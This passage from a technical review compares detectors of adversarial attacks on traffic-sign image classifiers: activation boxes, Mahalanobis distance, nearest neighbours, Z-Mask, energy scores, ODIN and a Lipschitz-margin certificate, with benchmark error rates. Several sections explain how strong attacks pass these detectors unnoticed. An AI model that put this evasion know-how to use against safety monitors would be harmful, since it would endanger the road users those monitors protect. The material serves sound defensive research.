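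An image therefore can't raise an alarm if each of its values is within Δ of the corresponding value in a single training image. On the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of clean inputs, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before.

This guarantee can be a drawback for attack detection. Cheng describes a single monitor for all the training images. With that design, if Δ applies to the pixels and is at least as large as the perturbation budget, every digital attack on a training image will pass undetected. Separate monitors for each class remove that certainty, because the attacked image is then compared with clean images of the wrong class, but a larger Δ still widens the monitor's ranges and makes misses more likely. Catching faint attacks therefore requires a Δ well below their perturbation budgets.

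### Distance from the class average

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, describe each class by its average activations and measure how far a new image lies from them. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference for less in directions where clean images vary a lot and for more where they hardly vary:

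D² = (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

Here a is the list of activations and μ_c is their average for class c. All classes share the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each neuron's activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show how this differs from a box. Suppose that four clean stop signs produce the activations (2, 2), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (8, 8), and that for simplicity "stop" is the only class. The average is (5, 5), both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. For an image that differs from the average by u on the first neuron and v on the second, the formula becomes

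D² = (5u² − 8uv + 5v²) / 9

All four clean signs have a D² of 2, so a threshold of 4 leaves some room.

| Activations of a new image | One box, from 2 to 8 on each neuron | D² | Mahalanobis distance, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | Accepts | 8.0 | Flags |
| (8.5, 8.5) | Flags | 2.7 | Accepts |
| (7, 7) | Accepts | 0.9 | Accepts |

In the clean signs, the two neurons tend to rise and fall together. At (7, 3), one is high and the other low. This combination is unusual, but the box accepts it because each value is normal by itself. At (8.5, 8.5), both values are slightly higher than any in the training data, but the combination is normal. An unusually bright sign might produce these values. An on-off monitor would accept all three images because both neurons are on.

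The full detector first changes the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, much like FGSM in reverse, because this tends to separate clean images from abnormal ones. At each of several layers, it then averages each channel to a single number and computes a score from these averages. It combines the layers' scores in a weighted sum.

Lee and colleagues learned the weights from attacked images, whereas the two monitors above needed only clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, learning the weights on FGSM alone instead of on the attack used in the test lowered the AUC from 0.958 to 0.939 for Carlini-Wagner and from 0.916 to 0.781 for DeepFool. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the same change lowered the AUC for DeepFool from 0.957 to 0.722.

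The score also measures distance to the average of the nearest class, regardless of which label the network predicted. If an attacked stop sign still has activations typical of stop signs in some layer, its distance there is small and the score looks normal, even though the predicted label is "speed limit 45". Measuring the distance to the average of the predicted class instead would expose that mismatch.

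### Does the Gaussian assumption hold?

D² is the right measure of how unusual an image is if each class's activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all the classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify these assumptions by pointing out that such distributions lead to exactly the softmax formula, but a network with a softmax output need not have Gaussian activations. Their better evidence is that assigning each image to the class with the smallest D² was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

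*Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that activations fit the Gaussian assumption poorly. The length (norm) of the activation vector varies much more than the Gaussian model predicts, and it strongly affects the score. Out-of-distribution images with short vectors systematically passed as normal. Scaling every vector to the same length brought the data closer to the assumption and improved detection. The tests used out-of-distribution images, so whether scaling also helps detect attacks remains to be shown.

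*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version of the method without the class averages, and it detected FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images about as well as the original. The method therefore seems to work for a different reason than the one Lee and colleagues gave, and a failed Gaussian test needn't rule it out. But if the test fails, a threshold taken from Gaussian tables can't be trusted, so the builder has to set it from the scores of real clean signs.

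Another problem is that Σ often has no inverse, because some combinations of neurons never vary in the training images. *Igeood* (2022) mentions the usual workaround, the pseudo-inverse, which gives those combinations no weight. Any change an attack makes to them would then add nothing to D². Adding a small constant to each variance avoids the problem.

### Do similar images have the same label?

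Carrara and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the data. Their method classifies the image, then finds the k training images whose activations in one layer are closest to the image's. The score is the share of these neighbours whose true label matches the network's prediction, and a low score flags the image as a suspected attack.

Suppose the network reads an attacked stop sign as "speed limit 45" and k is 5. From nearest to farthest, the neighbours are stop, stop, speed limit 45, stop and yield. One in five matches, so the score is 0.20. Carrara and colleagues also tried weighting each neighbour by one over its squared distance, or by 1/rank, which here gives (1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 0.15. The three versions performed similarly on OverFeat, an older network for everyday photographs. At the threshold where both error rates were equal, the best results had about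 15% false alarms and 15% misses.

A correct label needs only a few matching neighbours. With a threshold of about 0.002, the method accepted over 98% of the clean, correctly classified photographs and caught more than 40% of the FGSM images and more than half of those from L-BFGS, an early attack that searches for small changes.

These settings would need to change for traffic signs. Carrara and colleagues used k = 1,000, roughly the number of training images per class. GTSRB has 39,209 training images for 43 classes, an average of 912, and some classes are much smaller. Without weighting, even a clean sign from a class with 200 images could score at most 0.2. The method also has to store the activations of every training image. For an 84-neuron layer, this takes 3.3 million numbers, whereas each box takes 168.

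Most of the attacks that went undetected made the network confuse classes that look alike. For example, it labelled a jeep as a pickup truck and one breed of mountain dog as another. This is worrying for traffic signs because misreading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is the same kind of error, and a dangerous one. A stop sign read as a speed limit should be much easier to detect.

### Layers, clusters and box sizes

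Early layers respond to edges and colours that many classes share, so their activations are little help in judging whether a label fits. The last layers are closest to the label, and a strong attack pushes their activations towards the wrong class. Carrara and colleagues measured the effect on a newer network, Inception v3. The table gives accuracy with equal error rates, using neighbours weighted by distance. Both attacks had a budget of 16/255, and the clean group included, as a control, images with random noise of the same size.

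| Layer, from early to late | FGSM | 20-step version of FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| maxpool_5a | 58.3% | 60.9% |
| mixed_6a | 68.8% | 74.4% |
| mixed_6d | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| mixed_7a | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| mixed_7c | 74.5% | 52.8% |

Testing only with FGSM would favour the last layer, where detection of the stronger attack is barely better than guessing. However, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) found that the second-to-last layer did better than all the hidden layers joined together, averaged over 16 attacks. It compared six standard methods, including Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, on AlexNet and CIFAR-10. AlexNet has far fewer layers than Inception v3, which may explain the difference. Either way, the best layer for one network is only a starting point for choosing a layer in another.

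As a compromise, Henzinger and colleagues monitor several layers and accept an image only if its activations fall inside the boxes at every one. On handwritten digits, this mostly added correct alarms, especially when the network had been trained on few classes. But adding layers can never reduce the number of alarms on clean images and may increase it, so each layer's boxes may have to be larger.

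Using more clusters has the opposite effect, because it makes the boxes smaller. In the two-neuron example, three clusters would separate (2, 2) and (8, 8) from the pair in the middle. The boxes shrink to two single points and a square from 4 to 6. They now correctly exclude (7, 3), but they also exclude (7, 7), which is typical of a new stop sign. Likewise, in the earlier estimate, if 900 images split evenly into three clusters, each range is based on 300 images, and the estimated share of clean signs outside the box rises from 17% to 43%.

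Enlarging the boxes removes some of these false alarms. The single box in the example extends 3 units either side of its centre, so it must grow by at least 17% to include the image at (8.5, 8.5). On handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues needed an enlargement of only 9% to remove every false alarm. For GTSRB, they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10% because the classes had too few training images to give stable ranges.

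Ferreira and colleagues tested a modified version of box monitoring. They reduced the outputs of a layer's 128 neurons to two numbers and drew the boxes around those, whereas Henzinger and colleagues had projected to two dimensions only for a drawing. A standard rule suggested 17 clusters for GTSRB, but three worked better, with the boxes enlarged by 10%. For CIFAR-10, five clusters and a 35% enlargement worked best. Even so, the monitor flagged almost every clean sign in the FGSM test on GTSRB. The projection may be partly responsible, since two numbers can't preserve the ranges of 128 neurons, so the result is weaker evidence against the original design.

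A builder can choose how much to enlarge the boxes by measuring the enlargement each clean validation sign would need to fall inside, then taking the value that leaves an acceptable share of those signs outside. If the validation signs were near-copies of the signs used to build the boxes, that value would be too small.

### When the classifier is replaced

Each of these methods is fitted to a particular network. After the classifier is updated, the same neuron may respond to something different, making the old boxes or averages meaningless. The simple methods only need to be fitted again, but an attack detector that is itself a trained network takes more work to adapt. In *GraphRectify* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to reuse most of the existing detector.

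One attack detector takes activations from four stages of the classifier and converts those from each stage into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It links the nodes by similarity, passes information between linked nodes in two rounds, and computes an attack score from the result. Training uses clean images and images attacked with PGD.

When a new classifier arrives, the part that processes the linked nodes stays fixed. Only the conversion from activations to nodes is trained again, along with a small correction for each node:

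corrected node = new node + 0.1 · tanh(R(new node, old node))

The old node comes from running the same image through the old classifier, and R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no number in the node can change by more than 0.1.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of network on SVHN and on two sets of everyday objects, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, all at 32 by 32 pixels. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier and the attack detector at the same time.

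| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Old attack detector reused without retraining | 0.299 |
| New attack detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| GraphRectify without the corrections | 0.819 |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 |

The first row shows the risk of updating a classifier but not its attack detector. Attacked images tended to get lower suspicion scores than clean ones.

GraphRectify's advantage over training from scratch is less certain. With only 1% of the training data for the new classifier, GraphRectify did worse, at 0.764 against 0.789. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the detectors built from scratch were trained on only 100 batches of 128 images at most, while GraphRectify also kept what it had learned on the old network. Longer training might close that gap. On SVHN, where training could run six times as long, GraphRectify led by more, 0.938 to 0.819, so short training probably isn't the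 whole explanation. SVHN, which contains house numbers, is also the closest of the three datasets to speed-limit signs, but the experiments included no traffic signs.

The corrections require the old classifier to run alongside the new one on every image. A car would have to keep the old one just to support the attack detector, which removes much of the benefit of switching to a smaller or faster network.

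### Locating a patch

Activations can also show where in an image an attack is. In a convolutional layer, each channel is a small map whose positions correspond to areas of the image. *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) describes Z-Mask, which uses these maps to look for areas with unusually strong activations and covers them up.

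Z-Mask measures each activation in standard deviations from its channel's average over 500 clean images. Single extreme values are common and harmless, so the method averages over large windows, then over smaller ones within the areas that stand out, until only connected regions remain. This gives a heatmap for each layer.

Heatmaps from early layers locate a patch precisely but also highlight harmless objects. Deeper layers distinguish patches from harmless objects better, but their heatmaps are blurred. Z-Mask multiplies the early heatmap by the relevant region of the deep one and, if the remaining activation is strong enough, raises an alarm and blacks out the region. It learns its cut-offs from images with known patches, including patches that Rossolini and colleagues designed to cause weaker activations.

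On everyday photographs, a digital patch of 150 by 150 pixels cut the accuracy score of the object detector Faster R-CNN from 0.357 to 0.140, and Z-Mask raised it to 0.302. Faster R-CNN scored 0.308 with a larger patch of random colours and no defence, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from the patch covering part of the picture. Z-Mask detected printed patches in real photographs with an AUC of 0.986 on Faster R-CNN and 0.987 on RetinaNet, another object detector. But the clean photographs came from a different collection, and other differences between the two collections may have made detection easier.

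Z-Mask suits whole camera frames better than sign crops. Its averaging windows are at least 10 positions wide on maps of 400 by 500, and a 32-pixel crop has too little detail for windows that size. Hiding attacks leave no crop to check, but their stickers may still cause strong activations in the object detector's layers, so working on the whole frame helps against them too. Masking helps less against a poster over the entire sign, because nothing readable remains once Z-Mask has covered the poster.

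## Attack detectors that read the classifier's outputs

Detectors that read outputs use the classifier's logits or the softmax scores computed from them. The classifier produces these numbers anyway, so the simplest detectors add almost no computation. However, researchers designed most of the detection scores to spot unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images, not images that an attacker has altered to manipulate the outputs.

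### Flagging low confidence

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the softmax confidence is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on ordinary errors and unfamiliar images. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on images it misclassified, and a network for handwritten digits labelled random noise with 91% confidence. The rule still worked fairly well because correct answers usually had even higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.93.

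Attacks are harder to catch because the attacker can influence the classifier's confidence as well as its label. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit 45", and all other classes have negligible probability. If the logit for "speed limit 45" exceeds the logit for "stop" by m, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

| Lead m of the wrong label | Confidence | Alarm below 90%? | Alarm below 99%? |
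|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 95% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 99.3% | No | No |

DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, so its images resemble the first row. The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker set the lead with κ, and Aldahdooh and colleagues list a version with a high κ as a separate attack for fooling attack detectors. PGD keeps moving the image away from the correct label, even past the boundary, until it runs out of steps, so its images often resemble the last row.

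A stricter threshold gives limited extra protection. A threshold of 90% corresponds to a lead of 2.2 logits, 99% to 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9, so each step requires the attacker to gain only about 2.3 more. Each step also flags more clean signs that are blurred or far away.

### The energy score

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it stays the same if every logit falls by 5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that does respond to such a fall:

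E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The sum is the denominator of the softmax formula. Since the largest logit dominates it, the energy is usually close to minus that logit. Low energy counts as normal and high energy as suspicious. The two scores are closely related:

log(confidence) = E(x) + largest logit

The next table compares the two rules on invented logits for three classes. The simple rule flags inputs with confidence below 90%, and the energy rule flags inputs with energy above −8.

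| Image | Logits for "stop", "speed limit 45" and "yield" | Confidence | Simple rule | Energy | Energy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 9, 3, 1 | 99.7% | Accepts | −9.0 | Accepts |
| Hubcap | 4, −2, −4 | 99.7% | Accepts | −4.0 | Flags |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | 6, 6.1, 1 | 52% | Flags | −6.7 | Flags |
| Attack that pushes on | 2, 10, 1 | 99.95% | Accepts | −10.0 | Accepts |

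The hubcap has the same gaps between logits as the clean sign, so only their energy scores differ. In a similar pair of real images from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 picture (1.0) and a photographed house number (0.99), but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The attack that keeps going evades both rules and looks more normal than the clean sign on both scores.

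With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the simple rule missed an average of 51% of out-of-distribution images across six collections, and the energy score missed 33%. The energy score's average AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.919 compared with 0.909. On pictures of textures, its AUC was lower, at 0.852 compared with 0.885, even though it missed fewer of them at that threshold.

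Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images because it raises the logit of the correct class. However, the usual training loss depends only on the softmax scores, so adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing the loss. So although trained networks tend to give clean images low energy, training does not enforce this. Liu and colleagues also trained the network directly to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images, which reduced the average miss rate to 3.3% but requires changing the classifier.

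The evidence on attacks is mixed. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that attacked images tend to have high energy in ordinary classifiers, which would make them detectable, but have energies close to those of clean images in classifiers trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Making a classifier more robust could therefore make this detector less useful. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, tested a related density score and found that L-infinity attacks became almost undetectable as the maximum change allowed to each pixel value grew. The last two rows of the table suggest that this happens because larger changes can raise the wrong logit further.

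*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), a broader comparison, tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors that work with an already trained classifier and concluded that all were inadequate against attacks. Only two, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, partly detected FGSM and PGD images on a ResNet-50.

### ODIN

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It modifies the confidence rule in two ways. First, it divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

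S_i(x; T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Second, it makes a small corrective change to the image, which raises the score of whichever label the classifier has chosen:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here S without an index is the highest score. ODIN then classifies x̃ and raises an alarm if the highest score for x̃, again at temperature T, is at or below a threshold.

The Mahalanobis detector makes the same kind of change, which helps because it tends to raise the score of a familiar image more than that of an unfamiliar one. For signs, Ferreira and colleagues used a change of 0.0025, which is less than one level in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But the classifier's chosen label for an attacked image is wrong, so the change moves the image further in the attacker's direction. Liang and colleagues tested photographs and random noise but no attacks, so their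 results don't show whether the change still helps on attacked images.

ODIN reduced the miss rate on crops of unfamiliar photographs from 34.7% to 4.3% with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images. The reduction was smaller with a Wide ResNet, from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and step size separately for each out-of-distribution collection, using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but someone building an attack detector may have no examples of future attacks. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the method so that choosing the step size doesn't require out-of-distribution images.

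ODIN also did badly when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of images of everyday objects, and tested it on the other 20. The miss rate was 84.1% with the simple rule and 81.1% with ODIN. Traffic signs are probably closer to this case than to the easier ones, since many classes differ only in a digit or symbol.

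### What a temperature of 1,000 does to the scores

Dividing the logits by a large temperature makes them nearly equal, so every softmax score approaches one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.0233 for 43 sign classes and 0.1 for ten kinds of object. The top score always stays above this value. The next table shows scores before ODIN makes its corrective change, when one class leads all the others by 10 or 20 logits.

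| Temperature | 43 classes, lead of 10 | 43 classes, lead of 20 | 10 classes, lead of 10 | 10 classes, lead of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9981 | 1.0000 | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |
| 10 | 0.0608 | 0.1496 | 0.2320 | 0.4509 |
| 100 | 0.0256 | 0.0283 | 0.1094 | 0.1195 |
| 1,000 | 0.02348 | 0.02371 | 0.10090 | 0.10181 |

For N classes and a large T, the top score is approximately

S ≈ (1/N) · (1 + ḡ/T)

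where ḡ is the average gap between the top logit and all N logits, counting the top one's gap to itself as zero. At a temperature of 1,000, ODIN is therefore almost entirely a measure of how far the top logit stands above the average. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes later studies that credit ODIN's success to this return to the logits, and some of its successors simply use the largest logit.

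Ferreira and colleagues kept the temperature at 1,000 and set each threshold to the lowest ODIN score on the training data, which was 0.0237 for GTSRB and 0.1007 for CIFAR-10. By the formula, the top logit must exceed the average by about 19 to reach the GTSRB threshold, but by only about 7 to reach the CIFAR-10 threshold. The sign in the table with a lead of 10 falls below 0.0237 and raises an alarm, even though its ordinary confidence is 99.8%. In their FGSM test on GTSRB, this threshold flagged 92% of clean signs.

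Rounding the threshold also makes it imprecise. With 43 classes, a difference of 0.0001 in the threshold corresponds to 4.3 logits in the average gap ḡ, so a threshold printed as 0.0237 could correspond to an average gap anywhere from about 17 to 21 logits. Builders should keep more decimal places or set the threshold on ḡ directly.

A high temperature also hides the clearest sign of a boundary attack, a second class close behind the first. Suppose "speed limit 45" has a logit of 20.1, "stop" has 20 and the other 41 classes have 0. The ordinary confidence is 52%, so the simple rule flags the image. At a temperature of 1,000, the score is 0.02371, just above the threshold, and the image passes because one other high logit among 43 hardly affects the average.

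Liang and colleagues wanted this loss of detail. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the other logits varied more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. For example, a picture of a dog produced a fairly high logit for "cat" but a low one for "truck". At a low temperature, this variation lowers the scores of familiar images, and a high temperature removes most of the effect. The improvement in detection levelled off above a temperature of about 100.

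ODIN may still flag clean speed-limit signs more often than signs with few similar classes. Suppose a clean 30 sign has a logit of 20 for its own class, 15 for each of the seven other speed limits in GTSRB, and 0 for each of the remaining 35 classes. The average gap between the top logit and all 43 logits is then 17.1, and ODIN flags the sign at a threshold of 0.0237. A stop sign with the same top logit and no similar classes has an average gap of 19.5 and passes. Builders should compare the clean scores of different sign types before using one threshold for all of them.

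### A detector with a certificate

None of these scores guarantees that the detector will catch an attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that can guarantee detection for sufficiently small changes to the image. It uses the margin q(x), which is the top logit minus the second, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the logits can change. If the image moves by an L2 distance d, the list of logits moves by at most L · d.

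Suppose "stop" leads by q(x) on a clean sign, and after a change δ "speed limit 45" leads by q(x′). The "stop" logit minus the "speed limit 45" logit must have fallen by at least q(x) + q(x′). The most efficient way to reduce this difference is to lower one logit and raise the other by the same amount a. This changes the difference by 2a but moves the list of logits by only √2 · a, so

q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

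The attack detector has no access to q(x), but a margin can't be negative, so any successful attack within an L2 budget ε produces an image with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε. The detector flags every image whose margin is at or below that value. If L is 1 and ε is 0.5, it flags images with margins up to about 0.71.

The certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget can both change the label and avoid an alarm, whatever method the attacker uses and however much they know. It doesn't cover larger changes or limit false alarms, and a clean sign with a small margin will raise a false alarm.

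The budgets are very small. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, an L2 distance of 0.5 is the same as shifting every value by about 2.3 levels out of 255. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance more than three times as large. A sticker that changes a tenth of the pixels by half the range has a distance of about 8.8. Zhang and colleagues mention stickers on stop signs as a motivation, but that distance is far outside any budget they tested on colour images.

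### Estimating the limit

A full certificate requires a known L. Zhang and colleagues obtained one from SortNet, a network whose design keeps L at 1, although such designs usually reduce accuracy on clean images. For ordinary networks, the provable values of L are too large to be useful, so the method estimates a local value from the image itself. It runs a ten-step attack of its own on the image u, within the budget ε, to get an altered copy u′. It then computes

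L′ = (q(u) − q(u′)) / (√2 · ε)

and raises an alarm if q(u) + q(u′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Here q(u′) is the lead that the original label still has on the altered copy, so it is negative if the label has changed.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives q(u) + q(u′) ≤ q(u) − q(u′), which simplifies to q(u′) ≤ 0. The estimated limit cancels out, so the rule raises an alarm exactly when the detector's own small attack removes the original label's lead. This test is sensible because an attacked image lies within ε of its clean version, which has a different label, so some change within the budget must flip the label. A clean sign may have no such change. But the false alarm rate is then the share of clean images on which a ten-step attack can fool the classifier.

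The table gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate. The SortNet row uses the known limit, and the other rows use the estimate. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Classifier | Images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | 100%, 10.5% | 100%, 31.5% | 100%, 58.5% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 100%, 29.5% | 100%, 74.8% | 100%, 92.7% |
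| VGG16 after adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 94.9%, 7.0% | 97.0%, 18.0% | 98.4%, 29.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 97.4%, 2.8% | 97.5%, 6.5% | 97.0%, 14.0% |

Adversarial training reduces the false alarms so much because it leaves fewer clean images that a small attack can fool. The ImageNet results look best, but the same L2 budget is much stricter there because it is spread over many more pixels. The CIFAR-10 results are a better guide to sign crops of the same size, although Zhang and colleagues did not test traffic signs.

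A second version of the detector was also tested against L-infinity attacks on the ordinary VGG16. At a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, it caught every attack but also flagged 90.5% of clean images.

When the limit is estimated, the certificate covers only some attacks. For the ordinary VGG16, Zhang and colleagues count between 63% and 83% of successful attacks as both caught and certified, depending on the budget. Checking whether an attack counts requires the clean original, so testers can calculate this share in the laboratory, but a car can't check whether the certificate applies to the sign in front of it.

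### Access, cost and lost information

Outputs are attractive when a builder can't see inside the classifier, but the methods differ in what they need.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The top softmax score | One comparison |
| Energy | All the logits | One sum |
| ODIN | All the logits and the gradient | One gradient and a second classification |
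| Lipschitz margin, known limit | The two largest logits and L | One comparison |
| Lipschitz margin, estimated limit | The logits and repeated gradients | An attack of up to ten steps |

A closed recognition unit that reports only a label and its confidence allows only the first method. If it reports every softmax score with enough decimal places, a builder can also apply ODIN's temperature, because the logarithms of the scores are the logits minus a constant, and the constant cancels out. Computing the energy requires the logits themselves, because the constant doesn't cancel there. ODIN's corrective change and the estimated Lipschitz method also require gradients, so they need more than the classifier's outputs.

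Ferreira and colleagues found that ODIN took 0.025 seconds per image on a laptop, less than half the time their box monitor took, and used 1.5 MB of memory. The estimated Lipschitz method took 0.071 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card, which is too slow to check a sign in every frame at 25 frames a second.

All these methods discard a lot of information. The classifier reduces 3,072 pixel values to 43 logits, and the detector reduces those to a single score. If a stop sign with stickers produces the same logits as a genuine 45 speed limit sign, every method that uses only the logits must give both signs the same score, even if their activations differ. Attack programs also target the outputs directly, so a more successful attack often produces a more normal score.

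One design that Aldahdooh and colleagues review trains a small network on all the logits. This keeps the detail that a single score loses, but it can't recover information the classifier has already discarded. The tests they list for that design cover FGSM, iterated FGSM and DeepFool, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ.

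## Measured errors: some detectors miss attacks, others flag clean signs

In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested one detector of each type against the same attack, FGSM. ALOOC reconstructs the input image, the box monitor checks activations against stored ranges, and ODIN uses the classifier's outputs. All three monitored LeNet, a small 1990s network designed for handwritten digits. The benchmark is dated, and FGSM is the weakest of the standard attacks, but the results are still useful because they include the rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, for traffic signs and everyday objects.

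### Opposite errors on signs and objects

| Attack detector | Images | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | GTSRB signs | 22% | 59% | 81% |
| ALOOC | CIFAR-10 objects | 89% | 29% | 118% |
| Box monitor | GTSRB signs | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Box monitor | CIFAR-10 objects | 92% | 16% | 108% |
| ODIN | GTSRB signs | 92% | 2% | 94% |
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 objects | 14% | 81% | 95% |

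ALOOC missed most attacks on signs and flagged most clean objects in CIFAR-10. ODIN missed four out of five attacked objects in CIFAR-10 but raised few false alarms there, so testing it only on that dataset would not have revealed that it flagged nine out of ten clean signs. The box monitor flagged almost everything in both tests.

The last column shows how weakly the alarms were related to the attacks. A program that ignores the image and raises an alarm at random on a share s of all images has a false alarm rate of s and a miss rate of 1 − s, which always add up to 100%. A useful attack detector has a sum well below 100%. ALOOC on signs had the lowest sum of the six, at 81%. On CIFAR-10, ALOOC was worse than random, because it flagged 89% of the clean images and only 71% of the attacked ones.

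The box monitor flagged every GTSRB test image and had a precision of 0.31, so about 31% of the images were attacked. A program that never raised an alarm would have been right about 69% of the time. The published error rates imply that ALOOC was right about 67% of the time and ODIN about 36%. Their MCCs come to roughly 0.2 and 0.1, close to the 0 expected from random guessing.

### How one-sided errors arise

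If an attack detector's scores barely separate attacked images from clean ones, no threshold gives both few missed attacks and few false alarms. The threshold then determines which error is more common, and a modest shift in all the scores can reverse which one that is.

The numbers in the next table are invented, but the weak detector's errors resemble those in the benchmark. The table assumes that clean scores follow a bell curve and that attacked scores follow the same curve shifted upwards. Distances are in standard deviations of the clean scores.

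| Distance between the two groups | Threshold, relative to the clean average | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 above | 16% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1 below | 84% | 7% |
| 3 | 1.5 above | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.5 below | 69% | Under 0.1% |

The detector separates the groups equally well in the first and second rows, with an AUC of 0.64 in both. The only difference is that all the scores are two standard deviations higher in the second row, while the threshold is the same. A new dataset, classifier or camera could cause this shift.

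The last two rows apply the same shift to a much better detector, with an AUC of 0.98, and it also ends up flagging most clean images. So when a detector's errors are mostly of one kind, the cause may be a weak score or a badly placed threshold, and the two error rates at a single threshold aren't always enough to tell which. When the two rates add up to about 100%, as in most of Ferreira and colleagues' tests, the detector does no better than chance at that threshold, though it might do better at another.

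### What probably went wrong with the three thresholds

The causes of these errors are partly a matter of inference, but the way Ferreira and colleagues set the thresholds offers good clues.

ODIN's thresholds, 0.0237 for GTSRB and 0.1007 for CIFAR-10, were barely above the lowest possible scores. The GTSRB threshold also required the top logit to lead by much more than the CIFAR-10 threshold did, which makes it less surprising that ODIN flagged most clean signs but few CIFAR-10 objects of any kind.

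But a strict threshold doesn't fully explain the 92% false alarm rate. Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold to the lowest score on the training data. If clean test signs were like the tens of thousands of training signs, each would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring below all of them. The test signs must have scored systematically lower, or the threshold was not quite the one intended. LeNet may have been much more certain about images it had trained on, and rounding may also have changed the threshold.

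A similar calculation casts doubt on the box monitor's false alarm rate of 100%. Ferreira and colleagues drew its boxes around two numbers per image, so each box has four edges. The 900 training images show only 30 physical signs. With one box per class, and counting each physical sign once, a new sign from the same distribution would fall outside with a probability of at most 4/31, or 13%. Counting all 900 images separately would give at most 4/901, or 0.4%, which is too optimistic. If three boxes share the 30 signs equally, the figure is about 36%. They also enlarged the boxes by 10%, which should have reduced the probability. The reported rate is so far above these figures that ordinary variation between signs probably doesn't explain it. One possible cause is a projection to two numbers that didn't carry over from training to test images.

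For each class, ALOOC set the threshold at the average reconstruction error on the training images. German signs of one kind share a design, so a model that learns to reconstruct some can probably reconstruct the rest. A few overexposed or blurred training signs could then raise the average enough for most clean test signs to fall below the threshold. CIFAR-10's photographs of ships or dogs have much less in common, so a model may reconstruct the ones it has seen far better than new ones. Most new images would then exceed the threshold, whether or not they had been attacked.

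ALOOC flagged attacked objects less often than clean ones, which is harder to explain. FGSM may have pushed many images into a few classes with high thresholds. This would be easy to check by counting alarms for each predicted class.

### The cost on clean images

An attack detector that cancels the classifier's answer can do harm even when nobody attacks. Ferreira and colleagues report that LeNet alone had an MCC of 0.96 on clean data, and that adding a monitor lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.64. These figures don't match the false alarm rates in the FGSM test, because a monitor that cancelled every answer would reduce the MCC to 0. The comparison probably used different images or scoring. Either way, the loss is large for a system meant to improve safety.

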